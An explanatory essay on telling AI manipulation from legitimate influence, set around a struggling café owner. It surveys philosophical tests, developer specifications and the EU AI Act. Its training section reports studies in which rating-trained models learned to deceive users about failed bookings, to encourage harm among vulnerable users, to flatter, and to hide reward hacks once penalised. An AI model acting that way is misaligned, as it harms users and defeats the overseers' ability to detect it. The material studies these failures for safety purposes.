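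Without such a request, it matters whether the assistant is challenging a value or a factual claim. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether assistants support people's control over their own lives, takes off three points if a model subtly steers users away from a value they have stated, for example with counterarguments they didn't ask for, and seven if it says nothing about a factual mistake. By this standard, the assistant should correct Dana if she says the café makes a profit, but not argue if she says she would rather run a café than have savings. Her forecast is harder to classify because it is partly a claim about customers and partly a hope.

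Consent works badly when people change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrules an adult's choice about what she eats. If it agrees, her earlier instruction has no effect in the situation she made it for. The assistant could remind her of that instruction and then do as she says, but it would still be granting a request she had told it to refuse.

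### Describing the influence openly

The disclosure test asks whether someone could openly describe an influence to the person being influenced without upsetting them or making the influence lose its legitimacy. Anthropic's rules for Claude include a version of it. The test works well on the one-sided questions that were hard to classify earlier. If the assistant told Dana, "I am asking only about your worries because I think you are too hopeful," she would probably object, or at least bring up the busier mornings. The lender would do even worse if he admitted that he had mentioned Friday's rent to stop her comparing interest rates.

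By contrast, a plan to go through the losses first and the good news afterwards would still work if the AI described it to Dana, who might even find the conversation easier as a result.

But people can accept an influence after it is disclosed and still be worse off for it. In the experiment on index funds, the chatbot that steered people to the worse fund was just as persuasive when the researchers disclosed the bank's interest. Few of us are upset to learn that a bank wants to sell its own products. The test can also rule out an influence that is acceptable. If Dana's friend explained that he had praised her courage to keep her from getting defensive, she might feel handled, although he meant every word and wanted her to read the accounts.

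Another difficulty arises if the influence changes how people react to disclosure. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that convinces its users that covert influence and bypassing their reason are ordinary persuasion. Even if those users were told accurately what the AI was doing, they would see nothing wrong with it.

### Asking afterwards

Sometimes a person can judge an influence only later. If a friend stops Dana as she is about to sign for the second loan, she may be furious with him that evening and grateful a month later, once she has read the contract.

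Users' approval at the time is a poor guide to whether they will later regret a conversation. Among conversations that Claude users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. But Sharma and colleagues also found people who had sent messages the AI wrote for them and then regretted it, typically saying things like "It wasn't me." A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have missed these regrets. The regrets that do get reported are an undercount, because many people who are sorry they took a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it.

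Later approval is useless, though, if the influence has changed the person who is judging. Someone brainwashed by a cult will be glad it happened. Less extreme changes are possible too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots moved people's moral judgments in a direction the researchers had chosen, and the change was still there 14 days later. If a chatbot had made someone more lenient about lying, we would learn little by asking them two weeks later whether the chatbot was wrong to mislead them.

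We therefore need to know when to trust a later self. Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should trust their own future opinions. This is usually sensible, because Dana will know more about the café next year than she does now. But by then she will have forgotten what she had for lunch yesterday, and her opinion deserves less trust when she is drunk, exhausted or dreaming. So it would be better to ask her about the conversation after a good night's sleep than at three in the morning. It is much harder to decide whether a long series of conversations with an AI has put her in a state we shouldn't trust.

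### When the goals themselves can change

The three tests all rely on the person's own attitudes before, during or after the influence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that people's goals are too unsettled and too easy to change for these attitudes to provide a principled line. He thinks nobody has found a sound way to separate changing someone's goals well (counsel) from changing them badly (manipulation).

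Dana wants the café to survive and she wants evenings with her children, but she has never had to rank the two. Suppose she sees that she needs 30 more customers a day and decides she would rather be at home. The assistant may have helped her discover what she had wanted all along, or it may have given her a new preference. There may be no fact about Dana before the conversation that settles which happened.

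Byrnes thinks that the line between help and manipulation seems clear to us because of how we imagine free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say that he used you. When you act on your own wishes, we trace the act no further than you, as if those wishes had no causes, though hunger, upbringing and other people's remarks all cause them. If an AI could predict exactly how each sentence would change what Dana wants, it would have no obvious point at which to say that the rest was up to her.

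Whether we approve of influence also affects what we call it. People who are good at changing others' desires usually call it inspiration or leadership, and they buy books about how to influence people, not how to manipulate them. Byrnes expects that an AI with an aversion to manipulation could likewise keep behaving as before but think of it as helpful counsel. This is a problem for the disclosure test, because the assistant might sincerely describe an hour of one-sided questions as helping Dana gain perspective.

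Byrnes considers several solutions and rejects them. A developer could penalise an AI for any effect it has on what a person wants, but true information also changes what people want. The standard could instead be what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, but that may have no definite answer, and Byrnes sees no way to train an AI to aim for it. Or the AI could have no preference about what the person believes or wants. This comes closest to our intuitions, but he thinks it would make the AI a bad teacher, because explaining something difficult involves caring whether the listener understands.

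Carroll and colleagues reached a related conclusion mathematically. Developers usually train an AI to maximise a reward, which scores how well it satisfies a person's preferences, and assume that those preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the preferences change by writing the reward as *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and therefore how the person scores its later actions.

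Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI showed him some, he would become a believer and want to see more. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but once he is a believer, he scores each later one at +100. The AI's total score is therefore 0 after two exposures and +100 after three. The table shows what happens with four of the eight goals that Carroll and colleagues compare.

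| What the AI tries to maximise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's approval at each moment | The AI converts Bob, because the later scores outweigh the first |
| The person's approval at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step, because only the believer's opinion counts |
| Approval by the person as they were at the start | A therapy chatbot encourages a user's unhealthy thoughts because he approved of them when training began |
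| Improvement on doing nothing, by the standards of every self the person might become | The selves disagree, so the AI may have to do nothing |

All eight goals either reward some undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be much use. Carroll and colleagues also notice that our verdict on Bob depends on the story behind the numbers. If the same numbers described a man who dreads physiotherapy but would be glad of it once he had started, most of us would want the AI to encourage him. That supports Byrnes, because it means that knowing what each self prefers isn't enough to tell counsel from manipulation.

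Preventing all changes in people's values doesn't solve the problem either. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, by Nora Ammann, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones. The therapy chatbot in the table blocks legitimate change.

### Whether a rough line is enough

The most direct reply is that a vague line can have clear cases on both sides. Commenters on Byrnes's post pointed out that we can describe deception without mentioning free will. One person tells another something false or incomplete, and the other predictably forms a false belief and acts on it in a way that suits the first. By that description, the lender would deceive Dana if he hid a penalty clause, no matter how her wishes came about.

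Byrnes can accept this, because he wants a definition that would hold up even if a future AI, far more capable than people and with goals of its own, were searching for ways around it. He explicitly offers no opinion on language models. A rough line is much more useful for judging what an assistant has told Dana than for restraining that future AI. But companies already optimise their products for sales and attention, so gaps in a rough definition could matter well before such an AI exists.

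Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes people's plans from their basic values. If an AI tells Harms that a shop is closed, he changes his plan to go there, but he still wants the same things. If it tells him intense stories about the suffering of pigs, it may change how much he cares about pigs, and he doesn't want it to do that. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his case against this kind of rule. The rule works well for the break-even calculation, which tells Dana whether her plan will get her what she wants. It works less well if running a café has become part of who she is, because then the calculation could change how she sees herself as well as her plan. The rule might also be too strict, since many people are grateful to whoever first made them think about how animals live.

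Another commenter suggests that an AI should try to help people understand the evidence fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion. This avoids Byrnes's complaint about bad teachers. The assistant would work hard to show Dana where the 30 customers come from and try again if she misunderstood, but it would have no preference about whether she closed. This also fits Klenk's account, in which whether influence is manipulative depends on whether the influencer cares about showing people their reasons. The assistant would still have to choose which facts to explain first, and that choice could bias her.

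We could look for this bias by checking whether the outcome depends on the person. Another comment on the post imagines an AI that wants everyone to choose pink ponies. It adapts its arguments to each listener, but we can predict the result without knowing who the listener is. Good advice should often lead people who care about different things to different choices. If an assistant talked to a hundred café owners with the same finances, and those who loved the work closed their cafés as often as those who hated it, we should suspect that it was steering them. Agreement alone wouldn't prove steering, because drivers who learn that a bridge has collapsed will all take another road, whatever they care about.

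Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will shape what people want and try to set limits on how it does so. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. One of their limits, inner coherence, adds up the disagreement between the layers over time and keeps the total below a tolerance, ε:

*D*<sub>0</sub> + γ*D*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*D*<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ ε

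Here *D*<sub>t</sub> is the disagreement at step *t*, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give distant conflicts less weight. An assistant could reduce the disagreement by helping Dana find opening hours that leave her evenings free, but getting her to stop caring about the café or her evenings would work just as well. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, including one on how much the person regrets the result when looking back. The regret limit depends on the person's final preferences, so it has the same weakness as any test of later approval. Somebody also has to choose ε, since the formula doesn't determine it.

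Carroll and colleagues end with a more modest hope. People usually do an acceptable job of helping friends and children whose wishes are changing, without any theory of which wishes count. Perhaps AI systems could learn to make similar compromises, with people judging the doubtful cases. Byrnes worries that an AI could gradually shift the judges' standards too, which is a good reason to choose judges the system hasn't influenced. Dana could write down today what she would count as unfair pressure, or her sister, who has never used the assistant, could read the conversation and say whether it covered both sides fairly. If nearly everyone comes to rely on the same few assistants, it will be harder to find judges like her sister.

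## The rules that developers and lawmakers have written

A company whose assistant talks to millions of people needs written rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave, and both use these documents in training. The European Union has made some manipulation by AI illegal. The companies' rules are mainly about how a model influences someone, while the EU's ban applies only if the influence also causes significant harm or is likely to.

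### What the developers forbid

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and arguments, and by appealing to their emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". It may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude wouldn't want to tell someone how it is influencing them, or expects they would be upset to find out, it should treat this as a warning sign.

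The phrase "accurate and relevant" would rule out most of the companion apps' farewells, since the chatbot had nothing more to tell the user. It is less clear whether it rules out the lender's warning about Friday's rent, which is relevant to whether Dana should borrow but not to whether the rate is fair. Claude would have to work out which question the fear must be relevant to.

Askell and colleagues admit that it can be ethically complicated to tell manipulation from influence that respects a person's reason. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. They accept that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate.

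OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relied more on explicit rules, with examples of good and bad replies. Its section "Seek the truth together" forbade the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering could include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", which describes reply D well. A separate rule against sycophancy let the model empathise with a user's reasons for holding a view, but not change its own position just to agree.

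OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, the eighth since 2024, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The company dropped the heading about seeking the truth and arranged the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in practice, with the "red lines", OpenAI's firmest commitments, unchanged. In one of them, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy.

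In the new version, OpenAI says more about users who might change their minds. It gives the example of someone about to send an angry email they may regret. GPT, as the document now calls the model, can point this out and help the person reflect. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns GPT not to treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This is a good rule for Dana's case. An assistant might predict that she will close the café once she accepts the figures. It can show her the figures, but its prediction doesn't entitle it to steer her towards closing.

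Another new example resembles the case of Alice, who told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes a user who has asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. OpenAI says GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a while before deciding. It counts both placing the order straight away and refusing outright as mistakes. That seems right for a dessert, though a person who wanted a firm refusal wouldn't get one.

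The same version warns GPT not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Anthropic has a similar worry. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider what a user is asking for, the deeper goal behind it, the user's right to run their own life, and their long-term wellbeing, without being paternalistic or dishonest. Dana is asking for a yes, but her deeper goal is presumably a café that can support itself, so an honest forecast would help her more. She still decides whether to keep the café open.

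### Asking for persuasion and asking for agreement

In one example in the 2025 Spec, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." OpenAI approves of a reply that argues for taxes, beginning with the public services they pay for. It marks a reply as a violation if it says that the user is entitled to their opinion and the model isn't there to convince them. OpenAI explains in a note that it permits most persuasion if the user requests it.

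The example doesn't make clear which methods the request allows. If Dana wrote, "Talk me out of keeping this café," she would be consenting to one-sided arguments and would know to look for the other side herself. But it isn't clear that she would be consenting to the line about a good mother.

When nobody has asked for persuasion, the 2025 Spec let the model explain that a theory has no factual support but not try to persuade the user. In Costello's experiments, informing people worked as well as trying to persuade them. This restriction therefore probably doesn't make a model much less effective, but it also doesn't stop the model from having a large influence.

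Dana's case is more awkward because she asked GPT outright to confirm that the café will turn around. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask GPT to take a particular perspective, but GPT shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Read literally, Dana's request could count as an instruction to take the optimistic side.

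I would be a poor reading, because she wants to know whether the café will survive.

In a closer example from the 2025 Spec, someone who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI rejects the answer "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a white lie told to reduce anxiety. It approves of a reply in which the model sympathises, admits that it can't predict what she will do, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

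Dana could still ask for the best argument that the café will recover, and both companies would let their models write it. She would know that she was reading only one side, because she had asked for it.

### When another company sets the instructions

Many people use these models through another company's product. The lender could, for example, build a chatbot on one of them and instruct it to promote his loans.

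OpenAI gives each of its rules a level of authority. Nobody can override the top-level rules in a conversation, but developers and users can change many of the lower ones. In the 2025 version, developers could explicitly override the rules on objectivity, honesty and sycophancy. In one example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It adds that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies and could lead to action against the developer's account.

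The lender could therefore have a chatbot favour his loans without telling Dana why. It would be harder to justify instructing it to frighten her whenever she asked about interest rates, because that looks like the targeted manipulation that OpenAI's red line forbids. Anthropic also lets companies customise Claude, but Askell and colleagues don't let them turn it against its users, for instance by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. Friday's deadline is real, so the lender could deny that the urgency is false, but he would find it harder to deny that he was exploiting her fear.

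Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. On the day it published the new version of the Spec, OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattering language. But Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* shows that the change applied to the free and cheapest plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans.

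### A ban that requires harm

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, bans a short list of AI practices in Article 5. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and a regulator would have to establish four things:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
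- The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The ban again applies only if the exploitation materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

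The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in 2025. The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the law, but they aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed.

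One of the Commission's examples of exploiting an economic situation is an algorithm that targets people in severe financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory financial products. The lender's chatbot could be another example if his loan is bad enough and Dana is desperate enough. The Commission thinks temporary circumstances such as over-indebtedness may count, but loneliness doesn't count by itself, because anyone can be lonely. To be prohibited, a companion app that exploits loneliness would have to break the separate ban on manipulative techniques.

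Under the Commission's reading of "purposefully", a system can break the ban even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone. This can happen if the system learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people gave it better ratings for using them during training. This reading is close to Pepp's proposal, and it avoids having to find someone who intended the manipulation.

### Lawful persuasion and therapy

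The Commission's account of lawful persuasion is much like Anthropic's. It allows persuaders to appeal to emotion as well as reason if they are open about their aims, give accurate and relevant information, and leave people able to judge for themselves. The Act's introductory text adds that common and legitimate advertising is not in itself manipulation if it complies with other laws.

The same text protects lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment, if it follows medical standards such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent. A cognitive therapist who used an AI system with a consenting patient could rely on this protection, but it wouldn't cover a general assistant that asked Dana the same questions while discussing her café, because she isn't receiving treatment.

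But helpful influence can also fall outside the ban because it isn't likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to give up bad habits such as smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant, but the Commission considers the discomfort temporary and the health benefit greater. It therefore doesn't think the chatbot is likely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply.

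Anthropic's rules would forbid Claude to do this, since a subliminal technique bypasses a person's reason, however good the result. A disclosed stop-smoking programme would be easier to defend under either company's rules. People who choose to use one know which way it will push them, so the chatbot's aim isn't a hidden agenda. They may still not notice it picking out their change talk, and neither company's rules specify how much of a counselling method a model must explain.

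### The four replies

Suppose Dana lives in the EU and gets one of the four earlier replies from an assistant instead of her friend. The table shows how the three texts would probably apply.

| Reply | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: figures | Allowed | Allowed | Lawful |
| B: figures with warmth | Allowed if the praise is true | Allowed if the praise is true | Lawful |
| C: guilt | Forbidden | Forbidden, but less clear if she asked the model to change her mind | Illegal only if it impairs her decision and significant harm is likely |
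| D: one-sided questions | Forbidden if Claude is selecting her doubts to sway her | Forbidden if the model has an agenda; otherwise less clear | As for C, but harder to prove |

If the assistant knew that morning sales had doubled, giving the plain figures without saying so would break both companies' rules. OpenAI treats withholding such information as lying by omission, and Anthropic counts it as deception to create a false impression through selective emphasis.

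The kind reply needs a small change because Dana's friend has seen how hard she works, while the assistant has only read her messages. The assistant would be making a false claim if it used his words, but it could say that opening a café takes courage. Her courage isn't relevant to whether the café will recover, so Anthropic's wording gives Claude some reason to be careful about using it to change her forecast. The wording still allows Claude to be kind while it gives her the figures.

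The law and the companies' rules differ most on the guilt appeal. Dana can see that the assistant is trying to make her feel guilty, but the Act can cover a technique that people notice and still can't resist. Whether the appeal is illegal depends largely on the café's prospects. If the café has no realistic chance, the appeal may save Dana $3,000 a month, and a regulator would struggle to show significant financial harm. If the café would probably have broken even within a year, the same appeal could lead her to give up a viable business. Under the companies' rules, the assistant is at fault in both cases.

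The one-sided questions are harder for any of these rules to cover. OpenAI's rule covers selective emphasis only when it is used to pursue an agenda, and a model that asks about the rent only because Dana mentioned it last has no obvious agenda. The default of covering different perspectives fairly might apply, but OpenAI wrote it for how a model presents information, and a question presents very little information.

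Examples that are one reply long also can't show the problem. When a user in the 2025 Spec asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI approves of an answer that leaves the decision to the user and asks when things started to change and what felt different, but not what the user still likes about him. One such question is harmless, but ten in a row would be much like reply D. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have obvious answers and so don't teach GPT what to do in difficult cases.

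Both companies forbid the confident yes that Dana asked for, because nobody knows whether the café will recover. The EU's ban on manipulation may not cover that reply, even if it costs her another $36,000. She was already planning to keep the café open, so a regulator would have to show that she would have closed it if the assistant hadn't agreed with her. This requirement makes sense for a lender who talks someone into a loan, but it works badly for sycophancy, because a sycophantic model mostly helps people do what they already wanted to do.

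The harm requirement is useful in a law because regulators can impose very large fines. Without it, they could punish a company for harmless salesmanship or for a tactful remark that Cohen would call manipulation. A developer risks much less by telling its own model to avoid guilt trips altogether, so its rule can be stricter. But Dana can't enforce that rule. If Claude or GPT flatters her into another year of losses, the company has failed to meet its own standard, which it can change whenever it likes.

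## How to train a model for the boundary

A company's rule against flattery helps Dana only if training gets the model to follow it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people usually rate a reply right after reading it. At that point Dana knows whether she liked the reply, but she may not find out for months whether it was right. If she gives a thumbs-up to a reply that says the café will recover, she rewards the model for saying so and for any influence on her that she didn't notice.

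### What ratings teach

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how far this can go in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave it good ratings for encouraging them. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed out of their sight. They tended to give the chatbot bad ratings if it admitted the failure.

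Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. These users' profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to pick them out and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read a random sample of the conversations would have seen very little wrong.

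Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They named this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" after the human habit that Kunda described (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so we can't conclude that the model believed its justifications. Still, its behavior is close to what Byrnes feared, that an AI would keep manipulating people but describe it as helpful advice.

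The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows how such ratings affect a model during training, not how often real people give them. But real ratings seem to show a similar tendency, since Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their judgment.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward,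 which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, not an experiment, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the ratings. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and it released the update. It has since promised to treat such problems as a reason to stop a release.

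Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, have since worked out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. Developers usually train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then adjust the first model towards replies with high scores. In an idealised version of this process, each reply becomes more or less likely in proportion to a weight, e<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is its score and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user says something false. The odds that the model agrees then change like this:

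new odds = old odds × (average weight of agreeing replies ÷ average weight of correcting replies)

Suppose Dana wrongly believes the café made a profit in June, and before this training the model agrees with her 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. If agreeing replies have three times the average weight of correcting ones, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. If all the agreeing replies share one score and all the correcting replies share another, doubling β squares the ratio of weights, from 3 to 9. The odds are then 9 to 4, so the model agrees 69% of the time, even though the ratings haven't changed.

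Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy, and picking from more replies increased it further. On the rest, the same procedure reduced sycophancy, so training on ratings can also make a model more truthful.

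The equation also suggests that Dana's real question is riskier than a question of fact. A model that almost never agrees with an error has little agreement to amplify, but a model has no settled answer about next spring's customers, so it could either agree or disagree with Dana. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when people rate their own conversations, because the raters may share the mistake they are rating. This is untested, but it would apply to Dana's thumbs-up.

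### When persuasion training spreads

A developer might try to counter sycophancy by training the model on honest persuasion, so it can challenge Dana with good arguments. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, found that this can have a side effect. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 1,000 arguments on uncontroversial topics, after removing every argument labelled deceptive in the original collection. They then had simulated users say they did *not* believe various claims, and measured how often the model tried to persuade them without being instructed to.

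| Type of claim | Attempts before training | Attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

A model trained only on truthful arguments argued for conspiracy theories more than twice as often. It may have learned to take a side and defend it, whatever the merits. The study used one small model and one set of arguments, and another model judged the replies. None of the training examples called for agreeing, giving both sides or leaving the matter alone. Adding some that do might prevent the problem, but a developer who trains a model to challenge over-hopeful café owners should check whether it has also started arguing with owners whose hopes are reasonable.

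### Written rules and graders

Researchers have tested some of the possible remedies more than others, and few of the tests were about manipulation.

| Remedy | What developers add to training | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | A document of rules and examples | In use at OpenAI and Anthropic, with evidence about behaviour in general |
| Grader with a rubric | Another model's verdict on each conversation | Mixed results on manipulation of simulated users |
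| Delayed ratings | Ratings from people who have seen the outcome | Good results on shopping and similar advice |
| Simulated users | Long conversations with a model playing the user | Mostly used to make models more persuasive |
| Therapist-coded examples | Sessions scored on counselling scales | A proposal |
| Paired examples | The same reply in situations with different evidence | A proposal |

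A developer who trains a model on a written specification starts with the document and a large set of users' messages. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, the model criticises and rewrites its own replies using written principles, and a model then judges which of two replies follows them better. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason about the rules before it answers. Both methods reduce the developer's dependence on what users like.

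OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that its newer models comply with the Model Spec better than its older ones, though a small part of the gain comes from judging old models by new rules. It says training still falls short, partly because no set of examples covers every situation and because a model can give the right reply in training for the wrong reason. For example, a model trained not to make Dana feel guiltier than the facts support might learn never to mention her children. It would then avoid the subject even if she asked how closing the café would affect them.

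A grader is a model that judges conversations, preferably using a rubric, or list of criteria. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of a grader to stop the manipulation in their experiment. GPT-4o-mini judged each conversation, and the researchers removed any it considered harmful before training on the rest. They gave it a general instruction in some versions and a set of principles or a five-point scale of harm in others. In one version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The graders often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the trained model could still learn to encourage harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the grader had let through.

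These rubrics covered harm in general. A rubric for Dana's case could cover whether the assistant took account of every reason she gave and separated facts from forecasts, and whether any of her answers changed its next question. The grader would have to read the whole conversation, and the developer would have to check that the grader can judge these things as well as people can.

### Why penalising visible cues can backfire

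Penalising a list of recognisable moves, such as guilt trips and false deadlines, is much easier, but it still leaves the model rewarded for pushing people in other ways. Suppose a company rewards its assistant whenever a café owner takes its advice, and the assistant would advise one owner, Dana, to close. Say a guilt trip earns 5 points on average, one-sided questions earn 4, and a kind reply with honest figures earns 3. Training favours the guilt trip. If the company deducts 3 points for guilt trips, the guilt trip falls to 2 points and training favours the one-sided questions instead.

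Something like this happened when Williams and colleagues added graders to the booking setting. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Google saw a similar effect in a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's Gemini 4 Argon Safety Card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

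A model may be almost as effective without the visible tactics, since Sabour's agent with a hidden aim did as well without a list of such tactics as with one. The company should still penalize these tactics, because a guilt trip is bad in itself, but it should first stop rewarding the assistant for getting its way. It could instead reward the assistant if Dana can explain afterwards how many more customers she needs and what would change her mind, so that one-sided questions would have no advantage over balanced ones.

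Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise penalty, which applies to agreement itself. Whenever a user has said something false, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any reply that agrees:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing replies ÷ average weight of correcting replies)

If the ratio is 3 and β is 1, λ is about 1.1. The subtraction cancels the advantage of agreeing, so the model's rate of agreement with Dana's mistake about June stays at 20% instead of rising to 43%. They prove that this is the smallest change to ordinary training that stops sycophancy from increasing, but it doesn't reduce sycophancy below its starting level. They haven't trained a model with it, though earlier researchers reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement when choosing among several replies.

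To apply this penalty, a developer has to know that the user is wrong, which is possible for the profit in June but not for a forecast. The developer also needs a program that detects agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be expressed through selective framing. A model could learn to encourage Dana through its choice of facts without saying that she is right.

### Ratings after the outcome

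If people misjudge a reply because they can't yet see its consequences, developers could delay the rating until they can. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead. In its main setting, a simulated customer asks a shopping chatbot about three products, decides whether to buy one, and learns whether it does what they needed. The customer rates the chatbot only after learning this. The outcome depends on the product and not on how the chatbot described it, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

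Researchers trained one version of a small Llama model on immediate ratings and another on delayed ratings. Then 200 people tried the two versions.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two models apart until they found out what they had bought. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did. Training on delayed ratings also improved restaurant and course recommendations. It made much less difference on a general test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The model trained on delayed ratings scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 for the model trained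 on immediate ratings.

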